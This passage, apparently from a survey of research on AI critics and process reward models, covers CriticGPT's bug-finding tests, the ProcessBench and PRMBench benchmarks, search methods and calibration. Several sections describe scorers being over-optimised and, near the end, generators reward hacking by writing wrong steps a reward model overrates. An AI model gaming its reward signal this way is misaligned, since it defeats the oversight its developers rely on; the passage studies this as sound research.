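In most of the study, McAleese and colleagues assumed that finding more bugs leads to better ratings. They tested this more directly with programming competition problems, where a test suite shows whether a solution is correct. A rater had to choose between a solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and any benefit from critiques should raise the share of correct choices.

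To find suitable pairs of solutions, the researchers needed problems so hard that contractors couldn't easily recognise the correct solution. ChatGPT seldom solved these problems, so the researchers had to sample many solutions to get one that passed. They then generated one critique of each solution. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between the two solutions and could not run the code.

People were slightly more accurate with the critiques, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder.

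The researchers suspect the critic had too little computation compared with the generator. The generator had many attempts at each problem, while the critic had one attempt to find the bug in each solution. They did not test whether sampling more critiques would help. They also used an early critic without the search, so the finished CriticGPT might have done better.

This experiment also differs from the successful ones in the kind of error the critic may have to find. A planted bug is usually a small change to code that otherwise works, but a solution to a competition problem can fail because its whole approach is wrong or because it is too slow on large inputs. Seeing this may require solving much of the problem, so a critic that can't solve it may not be able to help. This explanation is only a possibility, because the study doesn't report what kinds of error the failed solutions contained.

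The experiment seriously challenges the idea that critics will help people supervise work they can't check alone. It comes closer to that situation than the other tests because the contractors struggled, but the critic available at the time did not help them. The researchers expect such tests to become more useful as critics improve.

### Bugs that critics find and discriminators miss

McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to detect tampering, following the 2022 study's comparison of critics with discriminators. They used pairs of good and bad programs, and added code from other sources to make the discriminators as accurate as possible.

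"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" also tested whether planted bugs had an obvious giveaway, such as an odd style of editing, that would let a critic find them without understanding the code. Small discriminators struggled to tell altered programs from unaltered ones, and accuracy improved steadily with model size. This suggests there was no trivial clue, although larger models could still have used subtler ones.

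In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. More generally, a discriminator's score was a poor guide to whether a critic would succeed. These results suggest that discriminators do not reveal all the information a model has about a program.

The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to measure a model's knowledge. As in the 2022 study, writing out a critique may have helped the critic find bugs. The critic and discriminator also learned from different data and rewards, so some of their mistakes would differ anyway. Comparing them therefore could not show how many bugs the critic had detected but not reported, and the team left that question to later work.

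### Short programs with artificial errors

The programs in the study were short, with averages below 400 tokens in the training data. Each was a single piece of code, so the critic never had to search several files or work out how a change would affect the rest of a project. Maja Trębacz, who developed the search for CriticGPT, later worked on reviewers for whole code repositories. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on that work, Trębacz (2025) reports that reviewers do significantly better with access to the whole repository than with only the changed lines.

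The critique format also suits bugs confined to one place. Some real bugs occur because several parts of a program each look reasonable but don't work together. A critic might notice such a bug and still have trouble explaining it through comments on separate passages, though the study did not test this.

Planted bugs also differ from the mistakes that models make naturally. CriticGPT did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A critic gets little reward for mentioning a kind of bug that contractors seldom plant, and the comment may count against it as a nitpick. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the errors instead, since the inserted errors might look more like a model's own mistakes.

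CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than ChatGPT, but the researchers say the number is still quite high. They also used only a single round of critique, so reviewers could not ask the critic to explain a claim, and no second model challenged it. For harder tasks, people might need AI help to judge the critiques, an idea known as recursive reward modelling. The researchers don't know when people would need this help, or whether critics like CriticGPT could provide it.

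### Whether better reviews produce better models

OpenAI wanted critics so that it could train better assistants. The most direct test would be to train one assistant on ratings from people who used a critic and another on ratings from people who didn't, then compare the assistants' code. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive, so the study shows only that CriticGPT helped people write better reviews.

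Better reviews would probably improve the ratings but might not improve the assistant. People make varied mistakes, some of which cancel out over many ratings. If they all use the same critic, they may make the same mistakes. For example, if the critic often flags programs for not handling unlikely errors, raters might favour programs full of unnecessary checks, and the assistant would learn to write them. The researchers acknowledge that consistent new biases of this kind could make training worse, even if each rater caught more bugs.

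When OpenAI announced the study, it said it was already beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into the process people use to rate ChatGPT's answers.

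## Testing whether critics point to the right step

McAleese and colleagues could check a critique against a bug contractors had planted. Researchers who built process reward models (PRMs) mostly tested them less directly, by measuring how often the solution the PRM chose in best-of-N had the right final answer.

A model can do well on best-of-N and still be poor at locating errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares an outcome reward model (ORM) with a PRM, both 72-billion-parameter models from Qwen, Alibaba's AI research group. When choosing among eight solutions, the ORM picked a correct one 68.9% of the time and the PRM 69.3%, averaged over seven sets of problems. But on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step, the ORM scored 38.9 and the PRM 78.3.

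### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Direct tests began in 2023. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. A label marked the first logical mistake in each solution, if there was one. In one example, the model sorts four words but drops "hypochlorite" at the fourth step.

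GPT-4 did best of the five models tested but was right only 52.9% of the time. People without special training found the task easy. On the four puzzles they labelled, their agreement was at least 0.979 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its mistake was and had it rewrite that step and continue. On puzzles about who holds which object after a series of swaps, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of the right ones. Rewriting a randomly chosen step corrected only 20.4% of the wrong answers. Some of the gain therefore came from trying again, but knowing the location more than doubled the correction rate.

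Tyen and colleagues also found a drawback to more thorough checking. When models judged every step separately, they wrongly reported more mistakes in sound solutions, since each extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

These results come from 2023 models tested on artificial puzzles. But *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that newer models still had trouble locating the first error in students' solutions to math problems, even when given a correct solution. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists other early tests, which used grade-school problems that soon became easy for the strongest models.

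### ProcessBench

In December 2024, largely the same group of Qwen researchers published a harder test, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. Of these, 400 are to grade-school problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each are to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two include olympiad-level problems. In each set, half of the solutions end in the right answer.

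The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics but hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts labelled each AI-generated solution, and if they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same label. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions for which five experts couldn't produce three matching labels.

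One problem in the benchmark asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution first states, correctly, that cosine repeats every 360°, then reduces 568° to 208°. Its third step uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to turn 208° into −28°. The fourth step correctly replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°, but the angle is already wrong. The correct answer is 152. A model gets credit only if it names the third step.

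ProcessBench measures accuracy separately on flawed and sound solutions. On flawed ones, the model must name the exact step that the experts chose. On sound ones, it must report that there is no error. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. For a model that gets 40% of the flawed solutions and 90% of the sound ones right,

F1 = (2 × 0.40 × 0.90) ÷ (0.40 + 0.90) = 0.72 ÷ 1.30 = 0.55

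An ordinary average would be 0.65. The harmonic mean stays closer to the weaker result, so a model can't score well by approving everything. It would get 0% on solutions with errors and 100% on correct ones, for an average of 0.50 but an F1 of 0. Researchers usually multiply the F1 score by 100 and average it over the four problem sets.

According to the labels, 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with the right final answer contained an error, compared with 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. On the hardest of these problems, a right final answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. Uesato and colleagues had found that such errors were fairly rare in grade-school mathematics when a reward model chose the solutions.

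In the first round of tests, Math-Shepherd's PRM, which learned from rollout labels, scored 31.5, while a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5. General language models, which Zheng and colleagues simply instructed to check each step, often did better. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 87.9. Every model scored lower on harder problems, some far more than others. Between GSM8K and the harder Omni-MATH, o1-mini fell from 93.2 to 82.4, while Skywork-PRM-7B, an open PRM, fell from 70.8 to 21.0.

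### PRMBench

ProcessBench records where the first error is but not what kind it is, and it has no labels for later steps. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) provided both in *PRMBench*. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain errors of a chosen kind. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with labels on all 83,456 steps. A case has 13.4 steps on average, about two of them wrong.

Some of the nine categories cover familiar mistakes, such as false statements, contradictory steps, and theorems used where they don't apply. One covers missing conditions, and another covers false statements made with great confidence. Two cover redundant or circular reasoning. The last presents only correct solutions, several to the same problem, to test whether the model accepts unfamiliar methods.

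The benchmark's score combines how well a model identifies wrong steps with how well it identifies correct ones, and random guessing gets 50. People scored 83.8. The best models, o1-mini and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, both scored 68.8, though o1-mini was tested on a sample of only 394 cases. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 47.0, which is worse than guessing. Several PRMs marked nearly every step as correct, including one that accepted 95% of correct steps but caught only 13% of wrong ones.

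Models did especially badly on redundancy, partly because PRMBench counts unnecessary steps as errors. PRMs trained on PRM800K usually learn to accept the dataset's neutral steps, which make no progress. A PRM that accepts such steps will fail on this category even if it has learned its training labels perfectly.

The errors are artificial, like CriticGPT's planted bugs, and may not resemble the mistakes models make naturally. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct, so up to 8% of the labels may be faulty.

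Song and colleagues compared PRMBench scores with best-of-8 results for seven PRMs and found almost no correlation. Math-Shepherd's PRM slightly outperformed Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM in best-of-8 (74.3% to 73.4%) but scored 18.5 points lower on PRMBench. The best-of-8 results were so close that their order may have been mostly due to chance.

### Rollout, model and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues at Qwen trained PRMs in what was then the usual way. They gathered about 500,000 problems with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and labelled every step using eight rollouts. These PRMs did no better than majority voting on average and were much worse at finding errors than a PRM trained on the smaller PRM800K dataset.

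To find out why, they compared PRMs trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on rollout labels, on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's judgments of each step, and on human labels. The table gives the average best-of-8 accuracy and the ProcessBench scores overall, on the easiest problems, and on the hardest.

| Labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench | GSM8K | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
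| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Model judge (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, because both PRMs were trained on the same solutions and only the labels differed. Rollout labels worked better than the judge's labels on grade-school problems but much worse on olympiad problems. The PRM trained on rollout labels accepted 91.2% of the sound GSM8K solutions but only 54.4% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, while the PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted 95.4% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions.

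One would expect this strictness from rollouts on hard problems, which often fail even after correct steps. But the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels was too lenient. It accepted 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions and located the first error in just 4.0% of the flawed ones. Rollout labels can therefore make a PRM too strict or too lenient, depending on the data.

Training on human labels gave the best result, even though it used the fewest solutions. The labels covered only problems from MATH, but their advantage carried over to harder problems. Some of that advantage may come from the solutions themselves, since OpenAI chose convincing wrong ones for its labellers.

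### How best-of-N hid the weakness

Qwen's three lower rows in the table rank in opposite orders on best-of-8 and ProcessBench. But their best-of-8 scores span only one point, and all three are below the 66.2% that majority voting achieved. It is safer to conclude that best-of-8 failed to separate these PRMs than that it favours bad ones.

Zhang and colleagues think the main reason is that best-of-N counts only final answers, while generators often reach right answers by wrong steps. Suppose only one of eight solutions reaches the right answer, and one of its steps is wrong. A PRM that detects the error will choose another solution, which best-of-N counts as a failure, while a PRM that misses it may choose the flawed solution and get full credit.

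ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. Averaged over the four problem sets, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. These averages are rough because one set has only seven such solutions, but the difference is far too large to be a result of the averaging.

Some process reward models (PRMs) had in effect become outcome models. A solution's lowest step score largely determines whether best-of-N selects it, both when the step scores are multiplied and when only the minimum is used. In four open PRMs, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the final answer, so these PRMs were often ranking solutions by whether the answer looked right.

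This also helps explain an oddity in the earlier work on rollouts. Wang, Li and colleagues had found in 2024 that PRMs trained on soft rollout labels chose solutions best when they ranked them by their highest step score, which tended to come late. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on rollout labels, while the product or minimum of the step scores worked better for those trained on human or model-judged labels. Rollout labels depend on whether the solution can still reach the right final answer, so an error in step 3 also lowers the scores of steps 4 and 5, and multiplying the scores counts the same error several times. The last score already reflects the whole solution, but using it alone amounts to using the PRM as an ORM.

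### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

To address this, the Qwen team combined two kinds of automatic label. For each solution, they used both the rollouts and the model judge to locate the first error, and kept the solution for training only if the two locations matched. They call this consensus filtering.

Rollout labels can be wrong because of what the generator does after a step, while a judge can misread the step itself. If the two methods' mistakes are mostly unrelated, they will rarely pick the same wrong location, so labels that pass the filter should be more accurate. Mistakes that both methods share will still get through, and these may be more likely because the same developer built the models behind both.

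The filter kept only about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Rollout labels are least reliable on hard problems, so the filter probably removes those more often than easy ones, though the study doesn't report this.

Hard and soft rollout labels gave similar results on 3 million unfiltered solutions, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that passed the filter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had masked the difference, and that soft labels teach a PRM to score correct steps lower when the rest of the problem is difficult. They also tried requiring more rollouts to succeed before labeling a step correct, such as at least half, but requiring only one worked best. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better for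 OmegaPRM, but they didn't filter their labels with a judge.

The finished PRMs scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. In best-of-8 they reached 67.6% and 69.3%, ahead of majority voting at 66.2%. The judge scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, so even the smaller PRM was better at finding errors than the model that had helped label its data. This is good evidence that agreement between two unreliable methods can produce better labels than either method alone.

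### Scores in 2026

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a PRM that reads the whole solution before writing an analysis of each step. The next table compares its 14-billion-parameter version with earlier models.

| Model | ProcessBench score from | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 2024 | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| Qwen's PRM, 7B | 2025 | 73.5 | 65.5 |
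| Qwen's PRM, 72B | 2025 | 78.3 | 68.2 |
| GPRM, 14B | 2026 | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 87.9 | 68.8 |

GPRM has the best PRMBench score of these models, but it is still nine points below people. Its training data included solutions with several types of deliberately inserted errors, which may have helped because PRMBench was built in a similar way. On ProcessBench, GPRM scores below Qwen's larger PRM, which is missing from the GPRM paper's comparison, and far below o1-mini. It leads GenPRM-7B, another recent PRM, by only 1.5 points.

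PRMs have improved slowly on ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) still found Qwen's January 2025 PRM the strongest overall in its comparison, although the paper's own method did better on the MATH problems.

Both benchmarks therefore still separate good PRMs from bad ones, but it is less clear that they separate the strongest general models. The GPRM comparison includes no frontier model from 2026, and o1-mini's ProcessBench score already left little room for improvement in 2024. *Reasoning Jury* (August 2026) leaves out ProcessBench because its solutions are much shorter than those in newer benchmarks. On Hard2Verify, the set of olympiad solutions with expert labels on every step, it reports scores of 85.8 for GPT-5 and 85.3 for the later GPT-5.4. Those scores cover all the steps, so they aren't comparable with ProcessBench's. Changing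 the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's score to 83.9, a larger difference than that between the two models.

### Where an error arises and where it shows

All these tests assume that a flawed solution has one first error, but the location of that error can be debatable. Suppose a solution to a shopping problem sets p = 40 for the price of a pencil in cents, and two steps later adds p to an amount in dollars. Someone checking the steps in order would accept the first of these steps and reject the addition. But changing the earlier step to p = 0.40 would make the addition correct, so one could also place the error there.

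*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that checkers that read forward often report where an error shows instead of where it arose. Its method, PRO, needs no training. PRO has a language model judge whether each part of a solution follows from what came before and whether it properly supports the next part. If a part passes the first check but fails the second, PRO splits it into smaller pieces and examines them again. It then lists up to five places where the error might have started, rewrites each one, and checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. Finally, it picks the most likely origin in a final comparison.

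PRO made little difference on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. For four language models, F1 scores calculated from the reported accuracies changed by between −0.2 and +1.1 points compared with GoV, which only checks forward. The solutions average about five steps, so an error can affect few later steps before it shows. On medical reasoning, the gains were between 2 and 20 points, but PRO also rejected sound solutions more often. With one model, it accepted 71% of the sound solutions, compared with 82% for the forward check. In an arithmetic task of adjustable length, PRO was one point behind on the shortest problems and ten points ahead on the longest.

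These results support the claim that the distinction matters more in longer reasoning, but they don't show that human annotators would choose the same origin. In the medical and arithmetic tests, the researchers had inserted the errors, so the right location was wherever they had made the change. On the solutions that people labelled, PRO had almost no advantage.

Later steps can also change whether an apparent error should count as one, because a model may try an approach that looks wrong and then correct it. When Zhang, Jiao and colleagues gave their PRM access to the steps that followed, the share of cases in which it mislocated the first error fell from 37.6% to 15.7%. They attribute the drop largely to such corrections. Whether a mistake that is later corrected should count as the first error is a matter of convention, but a PRM used during a tree search has to score the step before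 any correction is available.

Even on easier questions, the studies define errors differently. DeepMind's annotators looked for the first major mistake and could pass over minor ones. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity, and PRMBench counts redundancy as an error. A critic that follows one of these definitions exactly would lose points under another.

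How often annotators agree on the first error depends on the material. On the simple puzzles of 2023, they agreed almost perfectly. On ProcessBench, the first three experts all chose the same step in 66.7% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones, excluding solutions that the researchers discarded. Some of this disagreement must come from experts overlooking errors rather than defining them differently. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, tried to reduce disagreement by showing annotators each other's labels and reasons when they differed, but still discarded about 15% of its data. "First error" thus has a fairly stable meaning in short solutions with explicit steps. For longer or harder solutions, the benchmarks keep mainly the cases on which experts could agree, so a high score is weak evidence that a critic can locate errors in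 the rest.

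## Step scores against plain sampling and tree search

A PRM that is often wrong about where the first error is may still help a generator give better answers. Researchers test this by giving several methods the same generator and a similar number of samples, and counting how many problems each method solves. Tree search relies much more on the scores of individual steps than best-of-N does, because it uses them to decide which partial solutions to continue.

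### When each method calls the scorer

| Method | What the generator samples | When the scorer runs | What a scoring mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | N complete solutions | Never | Nothing, but a common wrong answer wins |
| Best-of-N with an ORM | N complete solutions | Once per finished solution | An overrated wrong solution can become the answer |
| Best-of-N with a PRM | N complete solutions | On each step of every finished solution | The same, and one score that is too low can rule out a correct solution |
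| Beam search | Several next steps for each partial solution it keeps | After every step, before the generator continues | A correct partial solution can disappear for good |
| MCTS | New steps on promising branches, then rollouts | At the end of each rollout | Later samples go to a worse branch until the statistics improve |

The argument for search is that best-of-N wastes samples. If the generator makes a fatal mistake in step 2 of a 20-step solution, best-of-N still generates the other 18 steps. Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, give this as a main weakness of methods that score only finished solutions.

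Beam search is meant to avoid the waste by dropping bad partial solutions early. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, used a version that keeps the number of candidates constant. With 16 candidates and a beam width of four, the generator writes 16 possible first steps, and the search keeps the four that the PRM scores highest. The generator then writes four versions of the next step for each, making 16 again. This continues until the solutions are complete or the search has run for 40 rounds. Weighted voting then picks the answer.

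The drawback is that the PRM has to be right many times in a row. If only one of the partial solutions is correct, and at each step the PRM has a 5% chance of scoring it too low to survive, the probability that the search still includes the correct one after ten steps is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Best-of-N ranks each solution only once, when it is finished.

Feng and colleagues soften this by choosing the survivors at random, with weights. They estimate V, the probability that the generator will reach the right answer from a given partial solution, and weight each partial solution by

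√(V after the step ÷ V before the step)

If V is 0.25, a step that raises it to 0.36 gets a weight of 1.2 and a step that lowers it to 0.04 gets 0.4, so the search is three times as likely to continue from the better step. On GSM8K and MATH, this method did better than scoring only finished solutions.

MCTS can also recover from a bad score. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a version in which the search adds new steps to a branch and the generator completes a solution from there. The PRM then scores the result, and the search updates the average scores along the path. OmegaPRM instead checked results against a reference answer.

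### When correct samples are rare

A scorer's mistakes do the most damage on hard problems, where few samples are correct. Suppose 5% of a generator's solutions to a problem are correct, and a scorer accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, it accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is

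45 ÷ (45 + 95) = 32%

On an easier problem, where half of the solutions are correct, the same scorer would accept 450 correct solutions and 50 wrong ones, so 90% of the accepted solutions would be correct. A scorer can therefore look reliable on ordinary problems even if most of the solutions it accepts are wrong on the harder problems where people need it.

If the scorer accepted only 1% of wrong solutions, about 9.5 of them would pass, and the share on the hard problem would rise to

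45 ÷ (45 + 9.5) = 83%

Accepting every correct solution while still accepting 10% of wrong ones would raise the share only from 32% to 34%. On hard problems, reliably rejecting wrong solutions is therefore much more valuable than recognising the last few correct ones.

Voting can make up for a weak scorer. Suppose 200 of the 950 wrong solutions share one answer. Majority voting picks that answer over the correct one, by 200 votes to 50. If only accepted solutions vote, and the scorer accepts 10% of these 200, the wrong answer gets 20 votes and the correct answer gets 45. But this works only if the scorer is as likely to reject these 200 solutions as other wrong ones. If they all make the same mistake and the scorer misses it, all 200 pass and the wrong answer wins again.

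### More searching, worse answers

Increasing N can make best-of-N less accurate, as it did for Lightman and colleagues' ORM on easy problems. Beyond some point, more searching can raise the score of the chosen solution while making it less likely to be correct, which researchers call over-optimisation of the reward model.

Suppose 5% of the solutions to a problem are correct, and 0.1% contain a strange mistake that makes the PRM score them above every correct solution. The PRM ranks all other solutions properly. Best-of-N succeeds if it samples at least one correct solution and none of the overrated ones, which has a probability of

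0.999^N − 0.949^N

| N | At least one correct solution | At least one overrated solution | Best-of-N is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 37% |

The rare mistake hardly matters at first, but it eventually dominates. Where the decline begins depends on the reward model.

A PRM can be easier to exploit when it scores solutions from a generator it wasn't trained on. Snell and colleagues first trained a PRM on PRM800K and found that even best-of-N easily exploited it. They suspected a mismatch between the GPT-4 solutions in that dataset and those of their PaLM 2 generator, so they switched to rollout labels from the latter.

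Beam search optimizes more strongly for a PRM's scores than best-of-N does, because it selects for high scores at every step. Some solutions from Snell and colleagues' searches ended in repetitive steps that added almost nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

### Difficulty and budget, 2024

Snell and colleagues compared best-of-N with beam search on MATH500, with budgets of up to 256 solutions. Their best-of-N weighted each solution's vote by the PRM's score for its last step. They sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts.

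With small budgets, beam search was clearly better. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at the largest budgets it often fell behind best-of-N. The results also depended on difficulty:

- On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not.
- On the next two groups, beam search was consistently better.
- On the hardest group, neither method made much progress.

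Snell and colleagues think the PRM scores most solutions to easy problems correctly, so a stronger search mainly amplifies its quirks. On harder problems, the generator rarely finds a correct solution on its own, but step scores can guide it towards one. On the hardest problems, there may be almost no correct solutions for the search to find.

Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead search, in which the generator writes up to three more steps before the PRM scores the current one. This should make the scores more accurate, but it takes up to four times as much compute per candidate. With the same compute budget, it generally did worse than the other methods. They treat it as representative of MCTS with a PRM that is already trained, since it looks ahead similarly but leaves out the random exploration.

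The best method therefore varied from problem to problem. By choosing a method for each difficulty group, the team came close to beating best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation (for example, 16 solutions instead of 64). That figure excludes the computation used to estimate each problem's difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem, eight times the largest search budget. A version that estimated difficulty from the PRM's scores, without reference answers, kept most of the benefit at small budgets. But it used the same number of samples, so the method would save computation in practice only if estimating difficulty took much less of it.

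### No gain from tree search, 2025

By 2025, both generators and PRMs had improved. Cinquin and colleagues tested Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM on solutions by a Qwen mathematics model of the same size. The table shows average accuracy over 23 sets of problems.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Best-of-8, lowest step score | 72.2% |
| Beam search, keeping four partial solutions | 71.9% |
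| Best of 6 next steps, keeping one | 71.6% |
| Majority voting among 8 solutions | 71.4% |
| Best of 20 next steps, keeping one | 71.2% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| At least one of 8 solutions is correct | 79.8% |

Beam search and MCTS did not outperform the best version of best-of-8, though they were not significantly worse, and they generated considerably more text. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer them with this generator and PRM.

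Best-of-8 with the PRM was only 1.3 points more accurate than majority voting, which reached 71.4%. A perfect scorer would have picked a correct solution whenever one was among the eight, raising accuracy by 8.4 points to 79.8%.

The methods that relied most on individual step scores did worse. Choosing the best of 20 next steps was no better than choosing the best of six. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a search that keeps sampling next steps until the likely improvement in the PRM's score no longer justifies sampling more. It did significantly worse than best-of-8, though it should have worked well if the step scores were accurate.

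They attribute this to the scores being less reliable earlier in a solution. The correlation between a step's score and whether the final answer was right was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The MCTS version in the test used only the scores of finished solutions, which may be why it ranked well among the tree searches. The scores also predicted correctness better on GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM had been trained on, than on other problems.

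Part of this decline would occur even with a perfect PRM. The generator can make a mistake after a correct early step, so an early score can't predict the final answer as well as a late one. The correlations don't separate this unavoidable uncertainty from bad scoring. Both cause much the same problem for a search, which has to choose between partial solutions using scores that are weak predictors of how they will end.

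Snell and colleagues had found that beam search did better at small budgets, so the two studies seem to disagree. One possible reason is that the newer generator already solved most of the problems, and search helped little on easy problems in the earlier study. Another is that Snell and colleagues trained their PRM on rollouts from the same generator it later guided. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one generator and one PRM, though they expect similar results for other PRMs with the same weaknesses.

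Broader comparisons also found no method that was always best. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), the best method depended on the generator, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem. With the best method for each case, a 1-billion-parameter model outperformed a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH500, so the choice can matter a great deal. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty reached the same conclusion in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), after generating over 30 billion tokens with eight open models.

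### Scores that match the chance of success, 2026

A PRM's score is calibrated if it matches how often solutions succeed. Among partial solutions with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% should lead to the right answer. Best-of-N doesn't strictly need calibration, since adding the same error to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. It matters more when a system uses the scores to decide how many solutions to sample.

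Suppose a PRM says that a generator will solve a problem half the time. Five attempts then give a 97% chance of at least one correct solution. If the true success rate is 20%, the chance is only

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

and it would take 14 attempts to exceed 95%.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, divide the error in a score into two parts. One is the PRM's error about the generator that wrote its training rollouts. The other is the difference between that generator and the one now in use. Suppose the PRM gives a partial solution 0.80, the training generator would succeed 70% of the time, and the current, weaker generator would succeed 40% of the time. The total error is

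0.80 − 0.40 = (0.80 − 0.70) + (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.10 + 0.30

so most of it comes from changing the generator. When the team tested a PRM with a generator of 2 billion parameters, its scores were too high on average, and the error was larger on unfamiliar problems.

BayesianPRM has several output layers that each estimate the chance of success. A small network learns from separate data how much weight to give each layer for a given partial solution. The method then shifts weight towards the lower estimates. Suppose two equally weighted layers give 0.9 and 0.5. Their average is 0.70, and a moderate shift would lower it to about 0.61. If both layers gave 0.9, the score would stay at 0.9, so the shift can't correct a mistake that all the layers share.

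Qiao and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks that include images. They measured expected calibration error, which groups similar predictions and averages the gap between predicted and actual success rates across the groups. They also used each PRM to choose among 16 solutions.

| Method | Calibration error | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | – | 54.3% |
| Standard PRM | 0.257 | 55.0% |
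| BetaPRM | 0.286 | 55.7% |
| DreamPRM | 0.286 | 55.6% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.186 | 56.5% |

BayesianPRM's calibration was much better than the standard PRM's, but it chose a correct solution only 1.5 points more often. BetaPRM and DreamPRM, two other recent methods, had worse calibration than the standard PRM but chose correct solutions at least as often. Small differences in accuracy mean little, because retraining a PRM with a different random seed often changed its result on a benchmark by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The table still suggests that calibration and the ability to rank solutions are partly separate.

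The researchers also varied the number of samples by problem, up to 16. BayesianPRM reached 56.1% this way, again ahead of the others. Varying the sample count is a more natural use of calibrated scores than best-of-N. But the reference values for calibration came from rollouts, so good calibration doesn't show that the PRM can tell correct steps from wrong ones.

### Rewarding steps during training

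Step scores can also serve as rewards when developers train a generator. This requires a more robust PRM than best-of-N does, because the generator can learn to write wrong steps that the PRM overrates, a problem known as reward hacking.

Early studies had mixed results. Shao and colleagues got better results with step rewards than with a single reward at the end, while DeepMind's team found no clear advantage. The best-known case against step rewards is *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes training a model to reason with reinforcement learning and lists process reward models (PRMs) and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) among its unsuccessful attempts.

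*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping PRMs. Two of them, as summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), are that in general reasoning it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The third is that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the process. The report still describes PRMs as good at ranking finished solutions and helpful in guided search, but in DeepSeek's experiments, their advantages during large-scale training were too small to justify the extra computation.

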